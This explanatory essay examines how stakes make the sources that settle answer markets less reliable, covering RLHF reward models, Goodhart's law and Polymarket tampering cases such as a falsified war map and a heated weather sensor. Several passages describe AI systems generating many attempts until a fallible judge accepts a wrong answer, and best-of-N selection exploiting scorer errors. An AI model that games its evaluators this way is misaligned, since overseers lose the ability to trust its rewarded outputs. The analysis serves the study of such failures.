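# How rewards make reliable information sources unreliable in answer markets

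## What is an answer market, and why does it need a source it can trust?

An answer market rewards answers according to how some source later judges them. The reward may be money or the numerical reward used to train an AI system. Examples include election betting, paid question sites, and much of the training behind chatbots. These markets need a reliable source because when the source errs, the rewards go to the wrong participants, and anyone who wants future rewards has a reason to study its errors.

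Suppose a man buying an old house wants to know whether there is damp behind the plaster of the north wall. He posts the question online with some photographs and a $100 reward. Three people answer yes and two answer no. A week later a surveyor inspects the wall and reports damp, and the three who said yes split the $100. The buyer is the asker and the five who replied are the answerers. The surveyor is the *source*, the person, institution, record or device whose judgement or reading determines who gets paid. Her report leads to *settlement*, the decision that closes the bet and fixes the payments. The *stakes* are the amount of money or other reward that depends on the source's report, here $100.

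The three would have been paid even if the wall were dry and the surveyor mistaken. *Ground truth* is a correct answer that someone can check independently of the source. Here, a builder could strip the plaster and look, but the buyer has not asked for that because it would cost more than the answer is worth to him. People often turn to a source because ground truth is expensive or will arrive too late. For some questions, such as whether an essay is any good, there may be no ground truth, so people can only rely on the source's opinion.

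### Who plays the source

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents corresponds to a probability of about 20%. The traders are the answerers. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, to change its rules, calls these contracts "event contracts". According to *Market Outcomes*, a help page from the US exchange Kalshi, each contract's terms name a source, and the exchange uses that source's information to determine the result after the contract expires. The sources Kalshi lists include the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars.

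Kalshi ranks the sources it uses to settle a contract on whether a golfer makes the cut at a tournament, starting with the tournament's governing body, followed by ESPN, other broadcasters and the Associated Press. Revisions to the official leaderboard after the contract expires do not count. A buyer is therefore predicting what the leaderboard will show at that point, which nearly always matches how the golfer played but can differ from it.

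On a paid question site, the source is usually the asker, who picks the answer that earns the fee, or the other users, who vote. In crowd rating, a client pays many people small sums to label pictures or grade search results. The client may pay for labels that match an answer key, which makes the key the source, or for labels that match what most other workers said, which makes the other workers the source.

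Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, has the same parts. The chatbot produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a human rater marks the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict which answers raters will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot, over many further answers, so that its output scores higher with the reward model. The chatbot is the answerer, and the score is its reward in the sense that training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rater is the source, and the reward model substitutes for the rater on answers that no human reads. Raters are also answerers themselves in the crowd-rating business that employs them.

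A rater or a surveyor is a *judge*, a source that evaluates answers by thinking about them, whereas a leaderboard or a thermometer only records. This distinction affects how a buyer can pay for information. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, observe that a buyer can price information with a formula called a proper scoring rule when ground truth is available, but that a human buyer or evaluator has to set the price when it is not. They put RLHF in the second group, so its results are limited by the evaluator's ability to judge the model's output. As models surpass their raters in knowledge, this becomes the problem of *scalable oversight*: judging AI answers that the judge could not have produced or fully checked.

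### Paying for an honest probability

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Take someone who believes there is a 70% chance that the surveyor will report damp. If they report 70%, they expect a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)², which is 0.063 + 0.147, or 0.21. If they exaggerate and report 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.25. It is also 0.25 if they hedge and report 50%. For any belief *q* and report *r*, the expected penalty is

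*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (*r* − *q*)², is zero only when the report equals the belief. Plausible formulas often lack this property. If the penalty were the gap without the square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and would do best by pretending to be certain.

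The "outcome" in the formula, however, is whatever the source reports. An answerer might put the chance of damp at 70% but, knowing that this surveyor finds damp in almost every old house, put the chance of a damp *report* at 90%. That answerer gets the best expected Brier score by saying 90%. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts of the report that settles the market, and these are honest forecasts about the wall only to the extent that the surveyor's reports match the wall's actual condition.

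### What makes a source reliable

A source's competence is how often it would be right if it were only trying to be right. Its incentives are what it stands to gain or lose by giving one verdict rather than another. A source can easily be good on one count and bad on the other. For example, an expert surveyor may have a brother who sells damp-proofing, and a scrupulous neighbour may be unable to tell damp from old paint.

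Kalshi's rules treat a source's competence and its incentives separately. When Kalshi names the Bureau of Labor Statistics as a source, it is trusting the agency to be competent. To keep incentives out, it bars employees of a source agency from trading the contracts that depend on that agency, along with anyone who holds material non-public information or could influence the outcome. As a result, the market loses the knowledge of the people who compile a statistic, who may know more than any trader about the next figure. In a filing with the CFTC, Kalshi also reserves the right to name a new source, even after trading has begun, if something materially affects the reliability or transparency of the old one.

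Most sources in daily life are reliable without such rules. The surveyor gains nothing by reporting damp that is not there. She also wants future clients, and a reputation for false reports would drive them away. She has learned professional standards that she follows even when nobody is watching. And with only a share of $100 at stake, none of the five answerers is going to bribe her or wet the wall to change her report.

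The surveyor's professional habits are her own, but she gains nothing from an error and faces no interference because so little depends on her report. If $500,000 depended on the same report, she might have a reason to get it wrong and others might interfere within hours, even though her skill hadn't changed. Concern for her reputation would protect the report for longer, but only until someone offered her more than the lost clients would have paid. This is one route to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target.

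It also limits what a track record can prove. Suppose the surveyor has filed 200 reports and later building work has confirmed every one. By a statistician's rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials), we can be about 95% confident that her error rate is below 1.5%. But that holds only for low-stakes reports like those 200, which nobody had a reason to pay her to falsify. For the report with $500,000 at stake, the record is still good evidence that she can recognise damp, but hardly any evidence of what she does if someone offers her a bribe.

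### Predicting a trusted researcher

Crowds can predict research findings fairly well when the source is a measured result. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses the full set of forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, an online service, between 2020 and 2024, which comprised 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters tended to overestimate the effects, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the measured effect. Crowds face a harder test when the source is one person's judgement instead of a measurement.

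The team behind Foretold.io, an online prediction platform, tried this and published the work in two posts in December 2019. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* covers the reasoning and the difficulties, and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* covers the design and results. The source was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tests a book by investigating a sample of its claims. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than the Continent. She spent three minutes on each claim and wrote down a first guess at how likely it was to be true, as a spread of probabilities.

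Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They came from a mailing list with ties to other forecasting platforms and to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. They did not know which claims she would examine, so they had reason to take care over all ten. She drew eight at random and spent six hours on them in total. To help her without swaying her, the organisers gave her the facts and references from the forecasters' comments but removed every probability and overall opinion. After reaching a verdict, she could read everything and revise it, but she never changed one. To check her consistency, she later spent three more hours on each of two claims and re-judged the rest from her notes after a week, with much the same results.

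The crowd did well. The organisers scored its average forecast with a logarithmic rule, which gives a perfect forecast 0 and worse forecasts more negative scores. The crowd averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses averaged about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. A comparison group of online crowdworkers also scored about −4, and a reader who took their central estimates at face value would have done worse than with her quick guesses. But the crowdworkers did not know whose judgement they were predicting and put in less effort, so the gap between them and the crowd is poor evidence about ability.

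Even without counting the organisers' own time, a crowd forecast used 20% more resources per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. The crowd supplied a little under three quarters as much information per unit of resources, and together these figures imply that it supplied about 87% of the information she did. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question, perhaps because one of the best forecasters tended to go first, or because Van Nostrand's first guesses were overconfident and averaging in almost anyone else's would have helped. The organisers called the project an exploration, with a small sample and a comparison group they added afterwards. Forecasters in two earlier, much smaller trials had predicted Van Nostrand's answers poorly.

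The rewards were modest. Each of the nineteen got a fixed fee plus a larger bonus based on how far they beat the crowd's average. After seeing the results, the organisers doubled the payments because they decided the scoring had been too harsh. They also noted that the payoffs had been too small. The crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, with $35 extra for the top three. The forecasters were motivated mainly by their interest in a question, and secondarily by the payout.

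The organisers acknowledged that their estimate of the crowd's value assumes that Van Nostrand is unbiased. One commenter on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* pointed out that she and the forecasters might share a bias, which would make the crowd look more accurate than it was. Another noticed that a forecaster who thought she was systematically wrong could not earn anything by saying so. The same commenter contrasted this with prediction markets, where good information is "graded by reality, not by some gatekeeper". Given the golf contract, the contrast is too favourable to prediction markets, but it is right about this design, because the forecasters' best strategy was to predict Van Nostrand's judgements, including her mistakes.

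The experiment shows that a crowd can predict a careful judge when little money is involved and the participants mean well. Nothing in the design paid her more for one verdict than for another, and the organisers could exclude a troublemaker from the next round. They hoped to scale the method up by having her judge a small random share of a much longer list. If she judges eight claims out of ten, a forecaster has an 80% chance of being scored on any given claim. If she judges ten out of a hundred, the chance is 10%, and the prize on a judged claim has to be eight times as large to keep each claim equally worth the effort. Each of her verdicts would then move eight times as much money. One of the organisers, replying to comments, expected fake accounts to become a problem at larger scale, and thought opening the system to everyone would take more work, especially as the prizes grew.

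## Why does money make a good source less informative?

Money can make a good source less informative in four ways. The source may bias its own judgement towards the verdict that pays. Outsiders may bribe it, threaten it or feed it false data. Answerers may search for wrong answers that the source accepts. And money may change who takes part, so that the verdicts no longer come from the kind of people who earned the source its reputation. Honesty protects a source against bias and bribes, but much less against false data or a search for its mistakes, and not at all against a change in who takes part.

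### When a false verdict pays

Suppose the wall in the old house is dry, and someone will make $500,000 if the surveyor reports damp. Without a bribe, she would wrongly report damp 1% of the time. A $100,000 bribe would raise that chance to 81% rather than 100%, because she might take the money and then lose her nerve. The bribe also has a 20% chance of being discovered, which would cost the briber $600,000 in fines and lawyers' fees. The bribe adds 80 percentage points to the chance of winning $500,000, which is worth $400,000 on average. It costs $220,000 on average, including an expected penalty of $120,000, so someone who cares only about money will pay it.

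In general, corrupting a source pays when

gain from a false verdict × rise in its probability > cost of corrupting the source + expected penalty.

With $100 at stake, the left side is $80 and the right side is still $220,000. The two sides are equal when the gain is $275,000. If this calculation is the surveyor's only protection, her reports on dry walls can be almost always right when the stake is below $275,000 and mostly false when it is above. In practice the threshold is less sharp, because people differ in their scruples and a surveyor who learns how much depends on her report may ask for more.

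The same condition covers a source that shades its own judgement. The gain is then whatever the surveyor herself receives, perhaps through a bet in a friend's name or through her brother's damp-proofing business. She controls the report, so she can raise the probability of a false verdict to nearly 100%. She has nobody to bribe, so the only thing to set against the gain, apart from any penalty, is her discomfort at doing bad work. Her expected penalty depends on how clear the case is. If the wall is clearly dry, a report of damp could ruin her. If it has one faint stain, two honest surveyors might disagree, and nobody could prove that she had shaded her report for money. Shading should therefore start with close cases, where people most need a judge and where she may not even notice herself doing it.

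Whether a bribe is worthwhile depends on what one person or group can gain, so the total amount of money in a market is a poor guide to the risk of bribery. A single trader who stands to win $1 million has a reason to spend $220,000 on a bribe. If the same $1 million is split among 10,000 people who each stand to win $100, none of them has a reason to spend that much, because the bribe would mostly enrich the others.

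In an open betting market, a would-be briber can also choose how much to gain. If everyone expects the surveyor to be right 99% of the time, a contract that pays $1 on a false report of damp costs about one cent. Half a million of them cost $5,000 and pay $500,000. With the bribe in place, each contract is worth 81 cents on average, so the average profit per contract is 80 cents, which is again the rise in probability times the payout. Betting on a source's failure costs less when people trust the source more. The need to find sellers limits the scheme, since a large order for an unlikely outcome pushes up the price and attracts attention.

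Outsiders can also tamper with a source's evidence instead of bribing the source. Wetting a wall with a sponge costs less than bribing a surveyor, and she will then sincerely report damp. Sellers can do the same to online ratings on a large scale by buying false reviews, and they have a reason to, because ratings affect which sellers get customers. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) modelled how Amazon shoppers form beliefs about a product from its reviews and from how much they trust those reviews. In their simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, left shoppers worse off and ultimately harmed Amazon too. Most of the shoppers' loss came from believing false reviews. General distrust of reviews also led to bad purchases, but sellers competed harder on price once ratings counted for less, which offset most of that harm. They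 also found that platforms have limited incentives to police manipulation. This weakens the penalty side of the condition, since a penalty deters only if someone wants to enforce it.

### Searching for an answer the judge wrongly accepts

An answerer can profit from a source's errors without influencing the source or altering its evidence. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong answers, and an answerer who does not know the right answer submits 20 different wrong ones. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that she catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

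Extra tries make the judge's approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of answerers have the right answer, which the judge always accepts, and half have a wrong one. When everyone gets one try, 95% of the answerers she approves are right. When those with wrong answers get 20 tries each, the figure drops to 61%, even though she judges each answer as accurately as before.

A larger reward makes more attempts worthwhile. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, each one earns an average of $5 when the prize is $100, so an answerer who needs $10 worth of time to write one has no reason to try. When the prize is $1,000, each one earns an average of $50, and it makes sense to keep trying until one is accepted. An AI system can produce another attempt for very little money, so even a small reward can justify many attempts. A better judge helps only in proportion, since halving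 the error rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. A judge who catches 99% of wrong answers has an 18% chance of accepting at least one in 20 attempts, but a 50% chance in 69. An answerer who revises a rejected answer until it passes may not intend to deceive anyone and may sincerely believe that the revisions are improvements.

Independence between tries is a strong assumption, and without it the chance of fooling the judge can be lower or higher. Suppose she is infallible on half of all questions and catches 90% of wrong answers on the other half. She still catches 95% on average, but 20 tries succeed only 44% of the time, because more tries don't help on the easy questions. But if an answerer discovers that she always accepts wrong answers with a confident tone and a long list of references, he can write every answer that way. Her 95% average is then a poor guide to how well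 she will judge later answers.

An average can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which are the ones a search selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines the common practice of having an AI system write many answers and a scoring system pick the best. With *N* tries, the winner tends to fall around the *N*/(*N* + 1) point in the range of scores, so with 99 tries it falls near the 99th percentile. Two scoring systems that agree on everything below that point will look almost identical in an ordinary accuracy test, yet picking the top answer may raise quality under one and lower it under the other. In a test with Tulu, a family of open language models, the estimated turning point came at 68 tries under normal conditions, but at three when the scoring system saw only the answers, without the usual question-and-answer format. Ordinary accuracy tests still give some warning,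 because the scoring systems that misjudged the top answers on the study's benchmark were also worse overall.

### Who turns up

In the Foretold experiment, the forecasters who predicted Elizabeth Van Nostrand's verdicts well took part mainly because the questions interested them. A much larger prize would have attracted other people, which could have changed the crowd's accuracy even if no individual behaved differently.

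The effect can be large when the source is a vote. Suppose 11 people vote on an unpaid question out of interest, and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right about 99% of the time. The site then starts paying everyone who votes with the majority, and 90 more people who know nothing join and vote by coin flip. The original 11 vote as before, but the majority of all 101 is right only about 75% of the time. If the newcomers are fake accounts controlled by one person, that person decides the result.

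Payment can also attract people who know more. A retired surveyor may answer questions about damp for pleasure, but a working surveyor has to charge for her time and will seldom answer on an unpaid site. Whether a higher fee brings in more good answers than bad ones depends on how easily people can collect it without knowing the subject. Payment may also displace the unpaid motives that made existing contributors careful.

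### How gaming muddles a score

So far the source has been either right or wrong, but often it produces a score, and the people who use the score know that part of it reflects gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) examines how much these users can still learn. In its model, people differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if they had nothing to gain by impressing anyone. They also differ in gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. As stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

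In a simple model, let *a* be how convincing an answer looks. Let *η* be how convincing it would look if the answerer just wrote down what they knew, which represents quality. Let *γ* be the answerer's gaming ability, here their skill at polishing answers, and let *s* be the stakes. Assume for now that *η* and *γ* are independent. A buyer sees only *a* and uses it to estimate quality with weight *β*, so each extra unit of *a* raises the estimate by *β*.

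The answerer gains from a higher estimate but finds each further bit of polish harder than the last. Their payoff is

*sγβa* − (*a* − *η*)²/2.

One more unit of polish brings in *sγβ* and costs *a* − *η*. The answerer stops where the two are equal, which gives

*a* = *η* + *sβγ*.

The buyer's best weight is the slope of the line that best predicts *η* from *a*, the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *a*. Since quality and gaming ability are independent, the covariance is just var(*η*), and the weight is

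*β* = var(*η*) / (var(*η*) + *s*²*β*²var(*γ*)).

The weight appears on both sides because each party responds to the other. More trust in polished answers leads to more polish, which makes the answers less trustworthy. The solution is the weight at which neither party wants to change its behavior.

If both variances are 1, the equation becomes *β* + *s*²*β*³ = 1. With no stakes (*s* = 0), *β* is 1 and the buyer can take answers at face value. At *s* = 1, *β* is about 0.68. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a follow-up by the same two economists, gives the same figure. At *s* = 10, *β* is exactly 0.2, because 0.2 + 100 × 0.008 = 1. In this version *β* is also the share of the variation in *a* that comes from quality, so at *s* = 10 one fifth of the variation between answers comes from quality and four fifths from polish.

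Suppose one answerer has a quality of 1 and no gaming ability, and another has a quality of 0 and a gaming ability of 1. At *s* = 1, their answers score 1 and 0.68, so the better answerer wins. Raising *s* to 10 leaves the first score at 1 but increases the second to 2, so the worse answerer wins.

The damage comes from *differences* in gaming ability. If everyone could polish equally well, var(*γ*) would be zero, all answers would rise by the same amount, and the buyer could subtract it. The buyer limits the damage by giving answers less weight as the stakes rise. If the buyer kept giving them full weight, people would polish far more, and quality would account for half of the variation at *s* = 1 and only 1% at *s* = 10. The follow-up shows that a buyer can do even better by committing in advance to give answers less weight than they turn out to deserve (0.59 instead of 0.68 at *s* = 1),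 because people then polish less.

Frankel and Kartik also point out that when more observers can see people's actions, those actions can become less informative to the original observers. For example, if landlords and employers start using credit scores that only banks used before, borrowers have more reason to manage their scores, and the scores may become worse at predicting default for the banks.

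A measure can lose information in this way even if the things it measures don't get worse. *CHASE* (2026) simulated 20 rounds in which documents in six fields, including books, retail and web pages, came to resemble whatever had ranked well before. The correlation between a document's rank and its independently judged quality fell in all six fields, by 0.018 for books and 0.107 for web pages, but stayed positive. Average quality barely changed in several fields and rose in retail.

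### When higher stakes make a measure better

Higher stakes made exam scores more informative in the best direct test, even though exams are a standard example of a measure that stakes corrupt. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studied the ENEM, an exam that Brazil's government created in 1998 to publish information about high schools, so pupils had little to gain from it personally. In 2009 the government redesigned it for university admission, and the federal universities, which are free and highly selective, began to replace their own entrance exams with it. Some switched at once and others took five years or more. About 81% of federal university students stay in their home state, so the same exam mattered much more to pupils in some states than in others.

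The study covers about 2.5 million final-year pupils at schools that took part in the exam throughout, whether or not it counted for admission. Reyes and colleagues compared score changes in states where universities adopted the exam with those in states where universities had not yet done so. The gap between private and public school pupils widened by 0.11 standard deviations, about 9% of its earlier size. The whole increase came from higher scores at private schools, and it was larger at those that used a test-preparation company's curriculum, which is the pattern a difference in gaming ability would produce.

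But the scores also became better predictors of how pupils did at university. Full adoption of the exam raised the correlation between scores and staying enrolled for three years by 23%, and the correlation with finishing a course within five years by 62%. Scores had predicted both outcomes only weakly before, so these increases are small in absolute terms. The correlation between scores and having a degree by 2019 rose by 0.033. The results were similar when the economists compared students on the same university course, so better matching of students to courses does not explain the increases. The wage results were inconclusive because most of the students had not been working long enough.

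Exam scores predict better partly because they reflect family background. Wealthier pupils prepare more, and they are also more likely to finish university for other reasons. Allowing for private schooling, income, parents' education and race removed 37% of the improvement in predicting three-year enrolment and 60% of the improvement in predicting finishing within five years. Allowing for the particular school removed more than 80% of both. Much of the new information in the scores was therefore about which school a pupil had attended. Still, the preparation seems to have taught more than narrow tricks. Private school pupils pulled further ahead in all seven areas of mathematics, and they tended to gain most in the skills that best predicted staying at university.

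According to Reyes and colleagues, the preparation that stakes encourage makes scores more informative if those who prepare more are the ones who would have succeeded anyway, or if preparing teaches something useful later on, provided that no opposite effect outweighs these. Their algebra leaves out changes in the spread of scores, so it gives the direction of each effect but no exact threshold. In the Brazilian case, pupils already faced stakes before the switch. Ambitious pupils were preparing for the universities' own exams, so some of the improvement may have come from redirecting that work to an exam closer to the school curriculum.

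*Muddled Information* concerns what a measure reveals about the natural action, so this result is consistent with it. A university may also care about gaming ability, if that ability consists of diligence and a capacity to learn. In the model above, suppose the buyer wants to know *η* + *γ*, with both variances still 1. With no stakes, *a* reveals only *η* and accounts for half of the variation in that sum. At *s* = 1 the equilibrium weight is 1 and *a* equals *η* + *γ*, so it accounts for all of the variation. At *s* = 10 people game too much, and the share drops to about 77%, which is still more than with no stakes.

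Stakes therefore help when what people do to raise their result indicates or causes what the buyer wants, and hurt when it does neither. Reviews do badly on this test. Frankel and Kartik think it plausible that sellers unscrupulous enough to buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products, in which case the ability to game reviews is a sign of poor quality.

The same reasoning applies to judges. A surveyor who earns nothing from an inspection may glance at the wall from the doorway, while a decent fee gets her to bring a moisture meter and stay for an hour. Each further raise improves her report less, because her skill and instruments limit how accurate it can be. But the gain from corrupting her grows in step with the amount at stake. Her reports should therefore improve as stakes rise from nothing, level off, and get worse once somebody meets the condition for corruption. The stakes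 at which her reports are most accurate depend on the costs of bribery and detection, and no general figure exists.

### Why a less gameable measure can attract more gaming

Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that making a measure harder to game can increase gaming, depending on how a market turns evaluations into rewards. In markets where the evaluation sets a price, such as a wage, a loan rate or a payment per point, this happens when gaming accounts for most of the variation in the measure. A partial improvement then increases people's trust in the measure faster than it reduces the opportunity for gaming. In markets where the evaluation only decides who gets one of a fixed number of places, making the measure harder to game always reduces average gaming.

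The linear model reproduces the first result. At stakes of 10, the weight is 0.2 and an answerer with a gaming ability of 1 puts in 2 units of polish. If the buyer finds a way to read answers that halves the effect of each unit of polish, the return on polishing halves at any given weight. But the buyer can also trust answers more, so the equilibrium weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.45 and the same answerer puts in 2.2 units. For a very small improvement in reading, polish increases whenever gaming accounts for more than half of the variation. For a halving, gaming must account for more than two thirds, and at these stakes it accounted for 80%. Although answerers waste more effort, the buyer is still better off because quality now explains 45% of the variation instead of 20%.

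Fixing the prize removes this feedback within a single contest. If the three best answers each win $100, the prize is the same however much the buyer trusts the ranking. But a buyer who comes to trust the ranking may well offer $1,000 next time, which restores the feedback. The surveyor's perfect record has the same drawback, because it is why someone might let $500,000 depend on her.

### The forms of Goodhart's law

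The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. As Frankel and Kartik quote it, a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version about measures and targets is a later paraphrase. In 1979, the psychologist Donald Campbell put a similar idea in terms closer to bribery, writing that using an indicator in social decisions exposes it to "corruption pressures".

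Writers on AI safety often divide Goodhart's law into four variants, which differ in how the measure diverges from the goal. *Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. Picking the highest score partly selects for luck, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests, even if nobody has tried to influence the score. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches scores so high that the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds, as with a scoring system that works well up to the 98th percentile and fails above it. A long search for an answer that the judge accepts can involve both.

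*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not change the goal. A wet sponge produces a report of damp without making the house damper, and a memorised exam trick raises a score without making anyone better at mathematics. The Brazilian results illustrate that this depends on the method used, because an hour spent on proportions may improve both the score and the student's mathematics. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, who studies the measure because rewards depend on it. Examples include bribery, fake reviews, polished wrong answers and the newcomer with 90 accounts.

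Only the adversarial variant requires someone with a stake in the outcome. Even when all 1,000 answers are sincere, noise and untested extremes can mislead a buyer who picks the one that looks best. Money makes these problems worse by funding more tries, but banning bribes and rewarding honesty would not remove them.

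## What happens when bets are settled by a reporter, a map or a vote?

When a published report settles a bet, some people try to change the report. In 2025 and 2026, bettors threatened a journalist to make him rewrite an article, and French police investigated whether someone had tampered with a weather sensor at a Paris airport. Someone drew a false Russian advance on a respected war map around the time a bet on that advance settled, and voters settling another bet ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a deal when it had not. All four cases involved Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with cryptocurrency. The largest documented profits came from pushing the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds.

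A contract has to name its source in advance so that traders know what they are buying, but then they also know whose report to influence. For a contract on whether Russia would capture all of Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 30 November 2025, Polymarket named the interactive map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. A second map, DeepStateMap, could be used if the ISW map was unavailable, but not if it was wrong.

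Kalshi bars a source agency's employees from trading contracts that depend on the agency, but an organisation that never agreed to settle bets may not even know which bets depend on its work. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 active bets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza (2025).

### A reading that has to be wrong only briefly

One of those bets was on whether Russia would take Myrnohrad, and users put $1.3 million into it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. One version of the contract, which ran to 21 November, depended on a single road intersection. Polymarket counted the intersection as captured if the ISW map showed any part of it in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost it, so a false edit would need to last only until the bet settled.

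On 15 November the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine showed a Russian advance that had not happened. A Polymarket bet settled in favour of those who had backed Russia, and then the advance disappeared from the map, as 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported. The Institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirmed and apologised for an unauthorised edit, but did not mention betting. It dated the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US eastern time, several hours later than 404 Media did.

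Some winners made a profit of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft, which implies that they paid about 0.3 cents for a contract that paid $1. Betting on a false report was this cheap because traders trusted the map and knew that Russia was not about to take the intersection. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. ISW did not confirm this, and neither organisation identified anyone who had both made the edit and placed a bet. ISW objected strongly to the use of its maps for betting, and began adding a note to the map while edits were under way to say that the day's assessment was not final.

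The suspected tampering in Paris also exploited a rule that let one brief reading decide a bet. Polymarket settled bets on the city's daily high temperature using an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), readings there jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on 15 April, and each jump set the day's high. On 15 April the reading had fallen from a late-afternoon peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual amount.

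NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The trader must have paid about half a cent for each $1 contract. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical size, and the trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. No other station in the area recorded the temperature jump. Météo-France, the national forecasting agency, filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. The police were still investigating in late April, and the popular explanations, a hair dryer or a lighter, came from online forums. Polymarket switched to a station at another Paris airport on 19 April, but dev.ua reported that it had not cancelled the suspicious contracts or refunded anyone.

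Changing thermometers does little if the highest reading from one station still settles the bet, because a few minutes of warm air can decide the day's result. A false reading can also hurt people who have no part in the bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's readings to plan take-offs and choose runways. Ruben Hallali, the head of a Paris weather firm, told Insurance Journal that he noticed the jump quickly because his firm certifies insurance policies that depend on the same station.

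### The vote, and the reporter the voters read

Many outcomes can't be settled by a single map or sensor, and people disagree about what happened. Polymarket refers these disputes to UMA, where holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond (Malwa, 2025, *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*). Others then have two hours to challenge it by posting their own bond (Fortune, 2024). If someone does, token holders can vote.

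In March 2025 Polymarket ran a $7 million contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March the implied probability rose from 9% to 100% and the contract settled as "yes", although Ukraine had not officially agreed to anything. Many users suspected that someone with a large holding of tokens had swung the vote that settled it. Polymarket called the alleged attack "unprecedented", according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). It conceded that the contract had settled too soon, but refused refunds because it said this was not a "market failure". The vote clearly went wrong, but nobody has proved why. Some voters may have misread the question or voted the way they expected others to.

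Someone who bribes a surveyor loses the money, but someone who buys tokens to swing a token vote can sell them afterwards. The attack costs only the value the tokens lose, plus any penalty. That loss could be large if the attack destroys confidence in the voting system. But someone who owns few tokens would bear little of it, and someone who already owns many may not need to buy more.

Token holders also rely on others for news of events, so traders have a reason to influence what they read. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, gives a first-hand account of this in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026). On 10 March 2026 Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, a city west of Jerusalem, and injured nobody. A Polymarket contract paid out if Iran struck Israel that day, but intercepted missiles did not count, even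 if their debris caused damage.

At first, strangers politely asked Fabian to say that the object was debris from an interception. One of them circulated a fabricated email in which Fabian seemed to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for getting Fabian to change the report. By 15 March a man who called himself Haim was setting deadlines and describing Fabian's family. He threatened to spend at least $900,000 to "finish" Fabian if he didn't change the report, and offered him money to change it.

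Little money depended on Fabian's report when he wrote it. According to The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March. Over the next few days, while token holders argued about the outcome, bettors wagered another $7 million, effectively on how the token holders would vote. One trader stood to win $1.6 million if the answer was yes, and two others stood to win about $400,000 each if it was no.

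The facts were open to some dispute, because the Israeli army's daily report mentioned no missile strikes. Fabian was confident that a warhead had landed, given the size of the explosion and what the army had told him, but he said he would not normally look further into such a minor blast. He considered giving in, because the detail hardly mattered to him. Then he realised that the bettors would come back with more demands, so he went to the police and published his story. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. On 16 March it was still accepting bets on the contract, with "yes" the heavy favourite.

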